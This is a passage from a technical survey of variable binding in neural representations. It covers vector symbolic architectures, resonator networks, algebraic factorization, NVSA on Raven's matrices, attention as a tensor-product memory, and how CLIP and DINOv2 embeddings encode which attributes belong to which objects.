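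To encode traffic scenes for automated driving, Mirus and colleagues bound each object's type to vectors for its horizontal and vertical position, then added the resulting vectors. With 256-entry vectors, the limit was about 10 objects of the same type, compared with 25 for a plain sum at the strong threshold. One likely reason is that nearby positions have similar vectors, so their crosstalk isn't random. They did not test enough objects to reach the limit with 512 or 1,024 entries.

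### Why large stores need something else

Linear growth in vector length is manageable for a sentence but not for a database. Storing a million pairs in one vector, with a million candidates and 99 percent accuracy, would take more than 50 million entries. Each of the million vectors in the item memory would have to be just as long, for a total of over 50 trillion entries. An ordinary table of a million rows could store the same pairs exactly, using about 20 bits to identify each item. Plate describes his representations as suitable for "small cohesive chunks", such as the spelling of a word, but not for a long list of unrelated words.

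Clean-up takes a lot of computation even for small structures. With 10,000 known items and 1,000 entries per vector, it takes 10 million multiplications, while element-wise unbinding takes 1,000. A classical Hopfield network could do the clean-up instead. This type of neural network stores patterns in its connections and settles into the stored pattern closest to its input, but its capacity is low. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) gives the limit as about $0.138n$ random patterns for $n$ units, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Newer versions can store far more.

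Chunking avoids the limit on a single vector by splitting a long sequence across several. To store the sequence *abcdefgh*, Plate encodes *abc*, *de* and *fgh* as separate vectors, adds these three to the item memory, and then encodes the whole as a sequence of the three chunks. No vector then has more than three terms. With chunks of ten, a sequence of 1,000 items takes 111 vectors: one at the top, ten below it and 100 below those. Finding any item takes three rounds of unbinding and clean-up.

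As with nested sentences, the drawback is that the item memory has to store every new chunk. Reading a chunked sequence also requires a stack to keep track of unfinished chunks and a classifier to distinguish chunks from single items. Plate simulated such a machine with 1,024-entry vectors but controlled the order of its steps by hand.

Kanerva recommends combining no more than about ten vectors, even when each has 10,000 entries, and storing larger structures as chunks in a long-term memory. This limit is very cautious, since the accuracy formula allows about 300 pairs with 1,000 candidates. It is based partly on George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. But some spare capacity is sensible because computing with vectors creates extra terms. Multiplying two records, as in the "dollar of Mexico" example, produces 100 terms if each record has ten pairs.

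For a continuous stream of data, a system can instead let old items fade. Frady and colleagues analyse networks that shrink the existing sum slightly before adding each new item. If the sum is multiplied by 0.99 each time, crosstalk levels off at about what 50 full-strength items would cause, however long the stream. The newest items are then easy to read, while an item from 100 steps ago has 37 percent of its original strength.

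### When no key is known

So far, unbinding has used a known key or tried every possible key. It is harder when a vector is the product of several unknown factors. Suppose an object has four attributes with 100 possible values each, and its vector is the product of four attribute vectors. There are $100^4$, or 100 million, possible objects.

We can't use similarity to find the factors one at a time. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) points out that a partly correct product is dissimilar to the full one, so a guess with three of the four factors correct is no more similar to it than a guess with none correct. Trying the combinations in turn would take 50 million attempts on average. Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* that storing the products of all the combinations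 as ±1 vectors of 10,000 entries would take about 125 gigabytes.

If the target product is exact, we can find its factors faster. We list the 10,000 possible products of the first two factors, multiply the target by each of the 10,000 possible products of the other two, and look for a result that is on the list. But a single wrong entry in the target would prevent an exact match, and vectors read out of a sum usually have many wrong entries.

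### Resonator networks

A resonator network keeps an estimate of every factor and uses each estimate to improve the others. For a product $c$ of ±1 vectors, it works like this:

1. For each factor, add all the candidate vectors and take the sign of each entry. This starting estimate is about equally similar to every candidate.
2. Choose one factor and multiply $c$ by the current estimates of all the others. If those were correct, only the chosen factor would remain.
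3. Compare the result with each candidate for that factor.
4. Add the candidates together, weighted by their similarity to the result, and take the signs. This is the new estimate.
5. Move on to the next factor, using the latest estimates, and repeat until nothing changes.

For three factors, the update for the first is

$$\hat x \leftarrow \operatorname{sgn}\!\big(X X^{\top}(c \odot \hat y \odot \hat z)\big)$$

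where the columns of $X$ are the candidates. The product of the estimates is approximately a weighted sum of all the possible combinations, so the network considers all of them at once without listing any.

Noise dominates the start of the search. With 100 candidates per factor, each starting estimate has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the correct vector. For four factors, step 2 multiplies three such estimates, which leaves a signal of about $0.08^3 \approx 0.0005$. With 10,000-entry vectors, the noise is about 0.01, or 20 times larger. *Cellular Automata Can Reduce Memory Requirements of Collective-State Computing* (2020) describes the network as bouncing around at random in this phase. If one estimate happens to move towards the right answer, it strengthens the signal for the others, which then strengthen the signal for it.

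Resonator networks are not guaranteed to find the correct solution. One version, which corrects for overlaps between candidates, always stays at the correct solution once it reaches it, but even this version may never reach it. Kent and colleagues report that resonator networks almost always converge if the problem is small enough for the vector length, and that these networks solved much larger problems than six standard optimization methods did.

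In simulations, the number of combinations a network could handle grew with the square of the vector length, so doubling the length quadrupled the number of combinations. This is far better than checking every combination, but it doesn't remove the combinatorial explosion. If the same rule holds as attributes are added, each new attribute with 100 values multiplies the number of combinations by 100 and so requires vectors ten times as long.

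Reported capacities also depend on how success is defined. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) allows up to six attempts of 80 rounds each, and defines capacity as the number of combinations at which half the trials still fail. Repeated attempts are reasonable because we can easily detect a wrong answer by multiplying the proposed factors and comparing the product with $c$. A system that has to work nearly every time must stay below this capacity.

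In tests with three and four factors, *FactorHD* (2025) found that a resonator network failed at $10^6$ combinations, while a version that computes inside memory hardware stayed 99 percent accurate up to about $10^{12}$. The paper's own method did better, but it adds extra information to the encoding, so it can't factor an ordinary product that another system has made.

### Recovering factors with algebra

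If we can choose the attribute vectors, we can avoid the search. *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2024) uses the fact that multiplying ±1 vectors is the same as applying XOR to 0s and 1s. The method builds the vector for each attribute value from a small set of basis vectors reserved for that attribute, instead of choosing each vector independently at random.

For example, let the colours use the basis vectors 110100 and 011010, and let the shapes use 000111. Green is the XOR of both colour vectors, 101110, and circle is 000111. The XOR of green and circle gives the product 101001. To factor the product, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for the colour vectors and $\gamma$ for the shape vector, each 1 if the vector is present and 0 if it is absent. The product has a 1 in the first position, where only the first colour vector has a 1, so $\alpha = 1$. The second position gives $\alpha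 + \beta = 0$ (counting 1 + 1 as 0), so $\beta = 1$. The last position gives $\gamma = 1$. The factors are therefore green and circle.

These are linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly by Gaussian elimination. Seven basis vectors provide 128 values, so four attributes with 100 values each need 28 unknowns. Searching for the answer instead would mean considering 100 million combinations. The answer is unique as long as no basis vector is the XOR of others.

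However, this works only for a single product without errors. One wrong entry can make the equations contradict each other, and correcting errors in a random code of this kind is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. If we add several objects together, we must also separate them before we can factor any of them.

*Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* solves both problems with a more structured code. It represents each object as a string of $N$ symbols from an alphabet of size $N$. The strings come from a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code in which two different strings agree in at most $K-1$ places. It then replaces each symbol with one of $N$ orthogonal vectors of length $N$, so an object's vector has $N^2$ entries.

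To read a sum of objects, we cut it into $N$ blocks. The vectors within a block are orthogonal, so we can count exactly how many objects have each symbol there. We can't tell from these counts which symbols belong to the same object, which is the binding problem again. But few strings of symbols are valid codewords, and a known decoding algorithm can find the ones that fit the counts. We then solve linear equations to get each object's attributes.

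Without noise, this method recovers up to $(N-1)/(K-1)$ different objects, rounded down. With $N = 128$ and $K = 4$, the vectors have 16,384 entries, there are about 268 million possible objects, and we can recover any 42 of them from their sum. Copies of the same object don't count towards the limit. The method also tolerates noise in each block up to half the length of one object's contribution. With fewer objects, it can tolerate larger errors in a few blocks.

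With $N = 7$ and $K = 2$, the method can separate six objects, but the paper gives two entirely different sets of seven objects that have the same sum, so no decoder could tell them apart.

This guarantee is much stronger than what resonator networks offer, but it was proved for vectors designed for the purpose. A neural network that produces such vectors from images would have to keep its errors within the limits, and the proofs don't show whether training can achieve that.

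## Networks built or trained with binding operators

Binding operators need suitable vectors, usually random ones, and roles that a designer has chosen. Raw images contain neither. Earlier systems that solved analogies with bound vectors started from symbols that something else, such as a parser, had to extract from the picture. Hersche and colleagues trained an image network to produce bound vectors directly from pixels.

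The neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA) solves Raven's progressive matrices, a type of puzzle common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of panels with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight candidates. A panel contains between one and nine shapes. Hidden rules govern the attributes along each row. For example, the number of shapes in the third panel may be the sum of the numbers in the first two.

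### Random vectors as training targets

NVSA uses the 6,600 object vectors mentioned earlier, each the product of random ±1 vectors for shape, size, colour and position. The trainable part is ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 512 outputs, one for each entry in an object vector. When a panel contains two objects, training pushes these outputs towards the sum of the two object vectors.

The network learns to map pixels to random target vectors, so perception doesn't have to supply those vectors. The designer still has to list the attributes and their values in advance.

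To read a panel, the system compares the network's output with all 6,600 object vectors. It then adds up the similarities for each attribute value to get probabilities, such as the probability that the top-left object is a square.

The network generalized well to new combinations of familiar objects, but not to objects that combined familiar attributes in a new way. This is expected, because the product for a new object is nearly orthogonal to every training target. Mixing sums of attribute vectors into the products raised accuracy on new objects to as much as 72 percent. As with Plate's mixtures, making object vectors more similar to their attribute vectors helps generalization but makes the objects harder to tell apart.

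### Reasoning with bound vectors

For reasoning, the system switches to block codes with 1,024 entries in four blocks. It represents a number by binding together that many copies of a base vector. If the base vector's active entry is at position 7 in a block, the active entry for two is at position 14 and the one for three is at 21. Binding the vectors for two and three adds their positions and gives 35, the position for five. To test whether the third number in a row is the sum of the first two, the system binds the first two vectors and compares the result with the third.

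The image network's output is often uncertain, so a panel's vector might be 0.8 times the vector for two plus 0.2 times the vector for three. Binding distributes over addition, so one binding operation covers every combination of possible values.

Another rule puts the same three values in every row, in a different order each time. The order of binding doesn't matter here, so binding a row's three panels gives the same result for every row. The system finds the missing panel by unbinding the last row's two known panels from the result for an earlier row.

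The table gives average accuracy on RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles, and on I-RAVEN, which has the same puzzles with different answer choices.

| System | Type | RAVEN (%) | I-RAVEN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCNet | neural network | 93.6 | 49.4 |
| CoPINet | neural network | 91.4 | 46.1 |
| SCL | neural network | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| PrAE | neural network with a search over rules | 60.3 | 71.1 |
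| NVSA | neural network with bound vectors | 87.7 | 88.1 |

DCNet and CoPINet probably owe much of their success on RAVEN to a flaw in the answer choices. Each wrong answer differs from the right one in a single attribute, so picking the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer without looking at the puzzle. I-RAVEN removes this shortcut.

NVSA's accuracy varies widely across puzzle types. On I-RAVEN, it solved nearly all puzzles with one or two objects per panel, but only 54 percent of those with a 3 × 3 grid of objects. When given the true attributes, it solved about 97 percent of the 3 × 3 puzzles in RAVEN, so its reasoning does not explain the low score. Training the image network on attribute labels also raised the RAVEN average to 98.5 percent. The hard part seems to be learning to produce the right vectors for many objects when the only feedback is the correct answer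 and the correct rules.

The speed advantage also depends on the puzzle. A 3 × 3 grid has 511 possible arrangements of objects, so the three-values rule alone has about 265 million versions to check. A full version of PrAE's search took 10.7 days to solve 2,000 of these puzzles from known attributes, while NVSA was 244 times faster and took about an hour. On two kinds of puzzle with smaller grids, the full search was faster, taking one or two minutes compared with 13 to 19 minutes for NVSA.

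### Learning the rules

NVSA uses hand-written rules. Learn-VRF, a 2023 successor, learns its rules from examples. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024) improved Learn-VRF into a system called ARLC in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*.

Binding these vectors adds the numbers they represent, and unbinding subtracts them. ARLC therefore gives every rule the same form,

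$$(c_1 + \dots + c_6) - (c_7 + \dots + c_{12})$$

where each $c$ is a weighted mixture of the known panels and zero. Training adjusts the weights, of which there are only 480.

Learn-VRF used six terms per rule, which is sometimes too few to tell two rules apart. Suppose an attribute has the values 9, 0, 9 in the first row, 6, 3, 9 in the second and 3, 2 in the third. Addition fits the first two rows and predicts 5. The three-values rule, written as the sum of another row minus the two known values, also fits them, since 18 − 9 − 0 = 9 and 18 − 6 − 3 = 9. But it predicts 13. With more terms, a rule can also include the columns, and the second column adds up to 5, not the 18 that the three-values rule requires.

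ARLC solved 92.4 percent of I-RAVEN puzzles after training on only one of the seven layouts, compared with 79.5 percent for Learn-VRF. ARLC was at least 98.6 percent accurate on combinations of rule and attribute that were absent from training, while an ordinary network scored between 15 and 75 percent.

We can't compare ARLC's 92.4 percent with NVSA's 88.1 percent, because ARLC received the attributes as labels and NVSA had to extract them from images. On 3 × 3 grids with known attributes, NVSA's handwritten rules reached about 97 percent, but ARLC's learned rules reached only 80 percent. ARLC treats the whole arrangement of a panel as one value, so it can't learn rules that move or combine individual objects. The comparison also includes the language model GPT-3, which scored 86.5 percent, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these results don't show how systems with explicit binding compare with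 current language models.

Explicit binding can also interfere with arithmetic on the bound values. Learn-VRF bound the position and number of objects to separate trained keys, then stored both in one vector. The keys kept position and number distinguishable, but binding or unbinding the resulting vectors no longer added or subtracted the numbers. Representing position and number separately and training on a single layout together raised accuracy by 8 points.

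### Attention as a tensor product memory

Transformers bind items differently, through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and returns a mixture of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query.

In the simplest version, the weights are just inner products. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that the output is then

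$$y = \sum_j v_j\,\langle k_j, q\rangle = \Big(\sum_j v_j \otimes k_j\Big)\, q$$

The sum in brackets is a tensor product memory, with keys as roles and values as fillers, and multiplying it by the query is the unbinding step. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that the same kind of memory appears in Teuvo Kohonen's work from 1972. The keys and values are learned in training instead of being chosen by hand like Smolensky's roles and fillers.

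Standard attention adds a softmax, which exponentiates the inner products and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if two keys of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, and a query points the same way as the first key but is ten times as long, linear attention returns $10v_1 + 6v_2$, so the wrong value is 60 percent as strong as the right one. Softmax gives the values weights proportional to $e^{10}$ and $e^6$, so standard attention returns about $0.98v_1 + 0.02v_2$.

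This sharper lookup needs memory that grows with the length of the text. The softmax weights depend on the query, so the layer can't add the pairs into one grid beforehand and has to store every key and value separately, much like slots. Linear attention needs only a grid of fixed size.

The fixed size limits how much linear attention can store. Schlag and colleagues trained attention layers to return exact values for given keys. With 64-entry keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, close to the limit of 64 orthogonal keys. Softmax attention had trouble only beyond about 500 pairs. The test is strict because it measures the error in the returned vector before any clean-up.

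Schlag and colleagues also changed how the memory stores a new pair. Suppose it records that the square is red, and someone then paints the square blue. Adding a second pair would make the key for the square return red + blue. Their delta rule first reads out the current value $\bar v$ and then adds only a correction:

$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - \bar v)\otimes k$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a key of length 1, the memory now returns blue. The network learns to set $\beta$ for each token.

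They tested this on Wikipedia articles with models of about 90 million parameters, and deliberately overloaded the memory by using 32-entry keys for passages of 384 tokens. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 29.6 for softmax attention, 33.0 for linear attention with plain addition, and 31.5 for the delta rule.

For longer texts, the comparison depends on how much memory each model may use. With equal memory, the delta rule scored 29.4 and Transformer-XL, a softmax model designed for long texts, scored 65.5 (lower is better). With about 48 times as much memory, Transformer-XL scored 25.5. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) therefore combines the two kinds of memory.

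### Transformers as approximate vector symbolic architectures

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, extends the comparison to whole transformers. On this account, attention weights perform a soft kind of unbinding, and the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) is a sum of bound pairs. Interference between these pairs might then be the cause when a language model confuses two variables.

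The link with binding follows from the equation above for linear attention, but it is an analogy for softmax attention, because a softmax layer compares the query with separate keys and never forms a bound pair.

The claim about the residual stream is weaker. Attention uses a key to select a value but adds only the value to the stream, so it may add a filler without its role. But the layer's weights could supply the role, because each of the layer's attention heads multiplies what it retrieves by its own matrix. If one head retrieves the agent and another the object, the sum of their outputs has the form $Ax + By$ that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, which keeps the two distinct. We would need experiments to find out whether trained heads specialize in this way.

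Dhayalkar reports no experiments. The paper suggests that attention works most like unbinding when the keys are nearly orthogonal and the attention weights are concentrated on a few tokens, but leaves open whether these conditions are sufficient. It proposes tests, such as inserting known pairs into a model's vectors and measuring how well a probe recovers the fillers.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) constructs a transformer whose queries and keys are tensor products. The roles are orthogonal and have length 1, so the inner product of a query and a key is the sum of their fillers' similarities in each role. This construction shows that a transformer can match role–filler structures exactly, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a transformer.

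### Fitting tensor products to ordinary networks

A more direct test is to see whether tensor products can reproduce the vectors of networks that contain no binding operator. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, did this with small recurrent networks. Each network read a list of up to six digits, compressed it into one vector, and produced another list from that vector. The method works like this:

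1. Guess the roles, such as each digit's position from the left.
2. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear map so that the sum of tensor products is as close as possible to the network's own vector.
3. Give the fitted vector to the part of the network that produces the output, without retraining it.
4. Count how often the output is correct.

The table shows the percentage of correct outputs for four tasks. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

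| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 |

The networks bound digits to positions when the task required it. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, a plain sum of digit vectors did nearly as well as any set of roles.

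None of the six sets of roles gave a good fit for networks that read and wrote in both directions, although those networks were only 83 percent accurate at copying.

The results were weaker for real sentences. For four sentence encoders of the time, a plain sum of word vectors did nearly as well as any structured code on most tests. The clearest exception was an encoder called SPINN, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier gave the same answer for the fitted and original vectors 76 percent of the time when the fitted vectors used roles from the sentence's tree, and 58 percent of the time when they were a plain sum. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training tasks could mostly be solved without sentence structure. This fits the finding by Mahowald and colleagues that people can usually tell who did what from the words alone.

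This method requires the experimenter to guess the roles. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) instead uses a second network to find them, and applies this approach to a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, repeated the list experiments with letters and four types of network, including transformers. Roles based on both positions gave correct outputs at least 97 percent of the time on average for every network type and task. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 roles based on both positions, so the good fits don't simply come from having more adjustable parameters.

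They also found good fits for seven large language models, using the vector at the full stop as a summary of the sentence. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they edited this vector to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, and the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

### What a good fit means

A good fit doesn't show that a network computes tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that it does. It doesn't even single out the tensor product among binding operators. The fitted code passes each product through a linear map $W$, and for a fixed role the result is just a matrix times the filler:

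$$W(f\otimes r) = A_r f$$

Circular convolution and element-wise multiplication can also be written this way, so the fits support a whole family of codes in which each role transforms its filler and the network adds the results.

A fit can also succeed without any shared structure. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, and the role vectors are too, the linear map can assign each filler-role pair its own unrelated vector. The network's codes for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" could then have nothing in common.

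Zhang and McCoy (2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*) fitted word and role vectors to models' representations of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The fits explained over 90 percent of the variance in text embedding models and over 60 percent in language models. Zhang and McCoy then used the fits to predict how a language model's vectors would change if the subject changed. Inserting the predicted vectors into the model affected its answers almost exactly as much as inserting real ones did. But the fitted vectors had 128 entries for words and four for roles, which is enough to give every pairing of the experiment's 82 words and three roles an independent code.

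Testing word-role pairs that were left out of the fitting gives better evidence. McCoy and colleagues fitted their code to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the code still worked when "scientist" was the subject. Zhang and McCoy found similar generalization in an exploratory test. Such generalization would not be possible if each pair had its own unrelated code.

### Why explicit binding isn't standard

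Some researchers have built tensor products into trained networks. Camposampiero and colleagues list one of these, a 2018 network that reasons about text, among the successful hybrids of neural and symbolic methods. But large models generally don't include a separate binding operator, and the evidence about why is indirect.

One likely reason is that ordinary networks develop much of the required structure when a task requires it, which reduces the benefit of building it in. The operators also have drawbacks. Dhayalkar lists the resources that large tensors require, approximate unbinding, interference between stored pairs and the need to design operators by hand. NVSA needed a complete list of attribute values, which is feasible for computer-generated shapes but much harder for ordinary text. In the tests by Schlag and colleagues, a fixed-size sum of pairs predicted text less well than softmax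 attention when memory wasn't restricted.

At least one form of binding is in common use, though. Many transformers mark a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key vectors through angles proportional to the position. This is closer to binding in a phase code than to a permutation, which is Dhayalkar's comparison. If we treat each pair as a complex number, the rotation adds to its angle, and a phase code binds two vectors by adding their angles.

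## Binding in image and text embeddings

An embedding is a single vector that summarises an input, such as a photograph or a caption. Embeddings make searching fast because comparing two inputs takes only one inner product. But the encoder has to fit every object in a scene into the same few hundred numbers, and most embedding models have no built-in binding operator. It is therefore an open question whether their embeddings preserve which properties belong to which objects.

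The most studied of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder work separately and produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. The cosine between an image's vector and a caption's vector measures how well the image and caption match. OpenAI trained both encoders on batches of captioned images from the web. Training moved each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch.

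### Matching by contents

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP photographs with two captions each. The right caption might mention a crouched cat and an open door, while the wrong one swapped the two adjectives. CLIP chose the right caption in 62 percent of 28,748 such cases from the ARO benchmark, where guessing would score 50 percent. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used computer-generated scenes with two objects, where either pairing is equally plausible. CLIP was right only 50 to 56 percent of the time. It matches images to captions largely by which things the captions mention, much as if each caption were an unordered bag of words.

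CLIP's training does little to make it learn binding, because the other captions in a batch rarely contain the same words in a different arrangement. Checking the words is usually enough to find the right caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues confirmed that standard tests have the same weakness. When they shuffled the words of the captions or the patches of the images, most models still matched images with captions nearly as well as before.

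Some models of the time did better. BLIP, which does not keep its image and text encoders strictly separate, scored 88 percent on the ARO attribute test. But models newer than the original CLIP still have the problem. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how well models handle the parts of a description separately and jointly. In one set of tests, SigLIP 2 scored 34 percent on the parts and 19 percent on the whole, and Qwen3 scored 45 and 33 percent. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on deliberately altered captions, was the clearest exception.

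### Pairings that CLIP stores but cannot match

A wrong match doesn't show that the pairing is missing from either vector. To check whether it was, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes separately on the image vectors and the text vectors. Each probe predicted the colour of one object, such as the cube or the sphere. On held-out scenes with two objects, the probes were 95 to 99 percent accurate for images and 99 to 100 percent accurate for text.

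A probe that detected only which two colours were present would be right half the time, so 50 percent is a fairer baseline than the 12 percent expected from guessing among eight colours. Even networks not trained to bind preserve some pairings. Uselis and colleagues found that linear probes could identify the objects in 71 percent of scenes from the image vectors of a network with random weights, compared with 96 percent for CLIP. This is possible because any nonlinear step before the objects are pooled can leave a trace of the pairing, as squaring did in the earlier example.

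As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to scenes, accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80 percent.

They also tried a search task, in which the probe has to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes. The probe was right more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own caption matching and a probe on a network with random weights were both at chance. The task doesn't test binding alone, because the red sphere makes the red objects outnumber the cubes by one, and a plain sum would record that too. But a probe could exploit this difference only if CLIP's vectors encoded the counts very precisely.

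So both encoders store pairings, and yet comparing their vectors doesn't reveal whether the pairings agree. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoders produce these vectors:

| | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 1) |
| red circle, blue square | (4, −1, 0) | (4, 0, −1) |

The two images have different vectors, as do the two captions, so a probe on either the image vectors or the caption vectors can tell the scenes apart. But every image has an inner product of 16 with every caption. The image encoder records the pairing in the middle entry and the text encoder records it in the last one, so the inner product never multiplies the two records together. If we swap the last two entries of each caption vector, each image has an inner product of 17 with the right caption and 15 with the wrong one.

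Koishigarina and colleagues did much the same to CLIP. They left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to multiply the text vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The resulting model, LABCLIP, raised accuracy from 58 to 95 percent on two-object scenes from CLEVR, a standard set of computer-generated images, and from 50 to 94 percent on their own set of scenes with animals.

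### How much binding information one vector holds

Probe accuracy on two objects says little about how much a vector preserves of a crowded scene. Huang and colleagues measure this in bits, using the object code $O$ and the feature code $F$ introduced earlier. If $Z$ is the encoder's output, its binding information is

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

which is the uncertainty about which objects are present, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know $Z$. They estimate the remaining uncertainty from the errors of a probe that predicts whether each possible object is present. A weak probe makes errors that a better one would avoid, so it underestimates the binding information.

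Some of this information requires no binding. A vector that shows there is nothing red in the scene has thereby ruled out every red object. Huang and colleagues therefore also subtract the information about features:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

Each image in the main test used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and showed 18 of the 36 possible combinations. Every colour and shape selected for an image appeared at least once, and most appeared several times. Identifying the objects takes 39.9 bits, of which the features account for 7.0.

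The encoder was DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions. It divides an image into patches and produces one vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole image. The table shows how much of the available information each probe recovered.

| Vectors | Probe | All binding information (%) | Beyond features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | linear | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Summary | quadratic | 44.9 | 37.9 |
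| Summary | deep network | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patches | attention, then quadratic | 92.2 | 94.1 |

This test has about a trillion possible sets of objects. The summary vector narrows these to the equivalent of 1.6 million equally likely sets, and the patch vectors narrow them to about nine. The task is easier with the patch vectors because they keep the objects apart, rather like slots. When an object was present, the attention probe almost always gave most weight to the patch containing it, so it could process one object at a time.

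The gap between the linear and quadratic probes suggests that the summary is not a sum of nearly orthogonal object vectors of the kind used in a vector symbolic architecture. If it were, a linear probe would work well, because testing for red ⊙ square would only require an inner product, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. But the linear probe recovered almost nothing beyond the features.

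A quadratic probe can also multiply entries together. Huang and colleagues tried a restricted version, in which the score for a red square is

$$\langle U_{\text{red}}\,z,\; V_{\text{square}}\,z\rangle$$

All red objects share the matrix $U_{\text{red}}$, and all squares share $V_{\text{square}}$. This restriction made a difference of only 2.4 bits. A code that records where each colour and each shape is would produce such a result. $U_{\text{red}}$ would then extract a map of the red objects and $V_{\text{square}}$ a map of the squares, and the inner product would be large if the maps overlapped. The experiment doesn't show whether DINOv2 uses positions in this way.

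Recovering the pairings requires multiplication, however they are encoded. This matters for models like CLIP because the inner product of an image vector with a fixed caption vector is a linear probe, so it cannot detect pairings that only a quadratic probe can find.

Despite CLIP's poor matching, its image encoder holds at least as much binding information as DINOv2. With seven colours and seven shapes, and with the average of the patch vectors added to the summary, CLIP held 48 percent of the information beyond features, compared with 42 percent for DINOv2. A version of CLIP that takes larger images held 56 percent. On real photographs, all three encoders held between 40 and 47 percent. When the researchers lowered the camera so that objects hid more of one another, DINOv2's share fell from 59 to 45 percent.

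All these figures measure what a probe can decode, which may be more than a system uses. For example, CLIP's matching score does not reflect most of the pairings that probes can decode from its vectors.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis and colleagues investigated how CLIP stores pairings. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contained it. The sum of two objects' vectors closely approximated the vector of a scene with both. For the set of scenes with animals, these sums explained 90 to 92 percent of the variance in text vectors and 75 to 84 percent in image vectors.

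The object vectors can also be swapped. Subtracting the vector for a red cube from a scene's vector and adding the one for a blue cube should give the vector of the edited scene. On CLEVR images, the real scene closest to the result was the intended one essentially every time if the two original objects had nothing in common, but 38 percent of the time if they shared a colour or shape.

However, sums of plain attribute vectors, which cannot record pairing, already explained up to 84 percent of the variance for text and 71 percent for images. In the earlier formula $u(c) + v(s) + w(c,s)$, the interaction term $w$ is small but carries the pairing. Subtracting the attribute vectors from CLIP's image vectors cut the probes' accuracy on attributes from 94 to 5 percent, but they still identified objects 85 percent of the time. Subtracting the object vectors instead made both attributes and objects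 nearly impossible to identify.

CLIP's scene vectors resemble those of a vector symbolic architecture, which also represents a scene as a sum of bound objects. But a binding operator makes every object vector by the same rule, including vectors for new objects. To test whether CLIP has such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict its scene vectors from a list of each object's attributes, then tested them on scenes made entirely of new combinations of attributes. Probes found the right attributes in up to 97 percent of the predicted image vectors but the right objects in only 17 percent. For text, the figures were 100 and 21 percent. Two other kinds of predictor did no better.

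CLIP thus seems to have something closer to a lookup table. In a summary for general readers, Uselis and colleagues write that it essentially memorises each combination separately. This may explain why images and captions fail to match. If both encoders followed a simple rule, they could agree about new combinations, but if each has its own table, nothing makes them agree about combinations that were rare or absent in training.

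I find this explanation plausible but not yet well established. The failure of three kinds of predictor doesn't prove that no simple rule exists, and the image sets contained only 24 to 96 possible objects, which is not much to learn a rule from. LABCLIP's success doesn't settle the matter either way, because CLEVR has only 24 possible objects and a matrix with 768 rows and columns is large enough to translate each object's vector separately, without any shared rule. Koishigarina and colleagues note that their test did not cover generalisation to new objects.

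The scenes in these experiments are also artificial, because no set of real photographs contains every combination of the relevant attributes. As a partial check, Uselis and colleagues used an image generator to make 625 realistic pictures of pairs such as a striped mug and a floral vase. Using the sum of two object vectors, they picked the matching picture out of four 81 percent of the time, even when one of the wrong pictures showed the same objects with their patterns swapped.

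### Models that learn to multiply

According to Uselis and colleagues, *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) suggests that recognising attributes fundamentally conflicts with recognising objects in a space like CLIP's. They trained their own models from scratch to test whether one embedding could do both.

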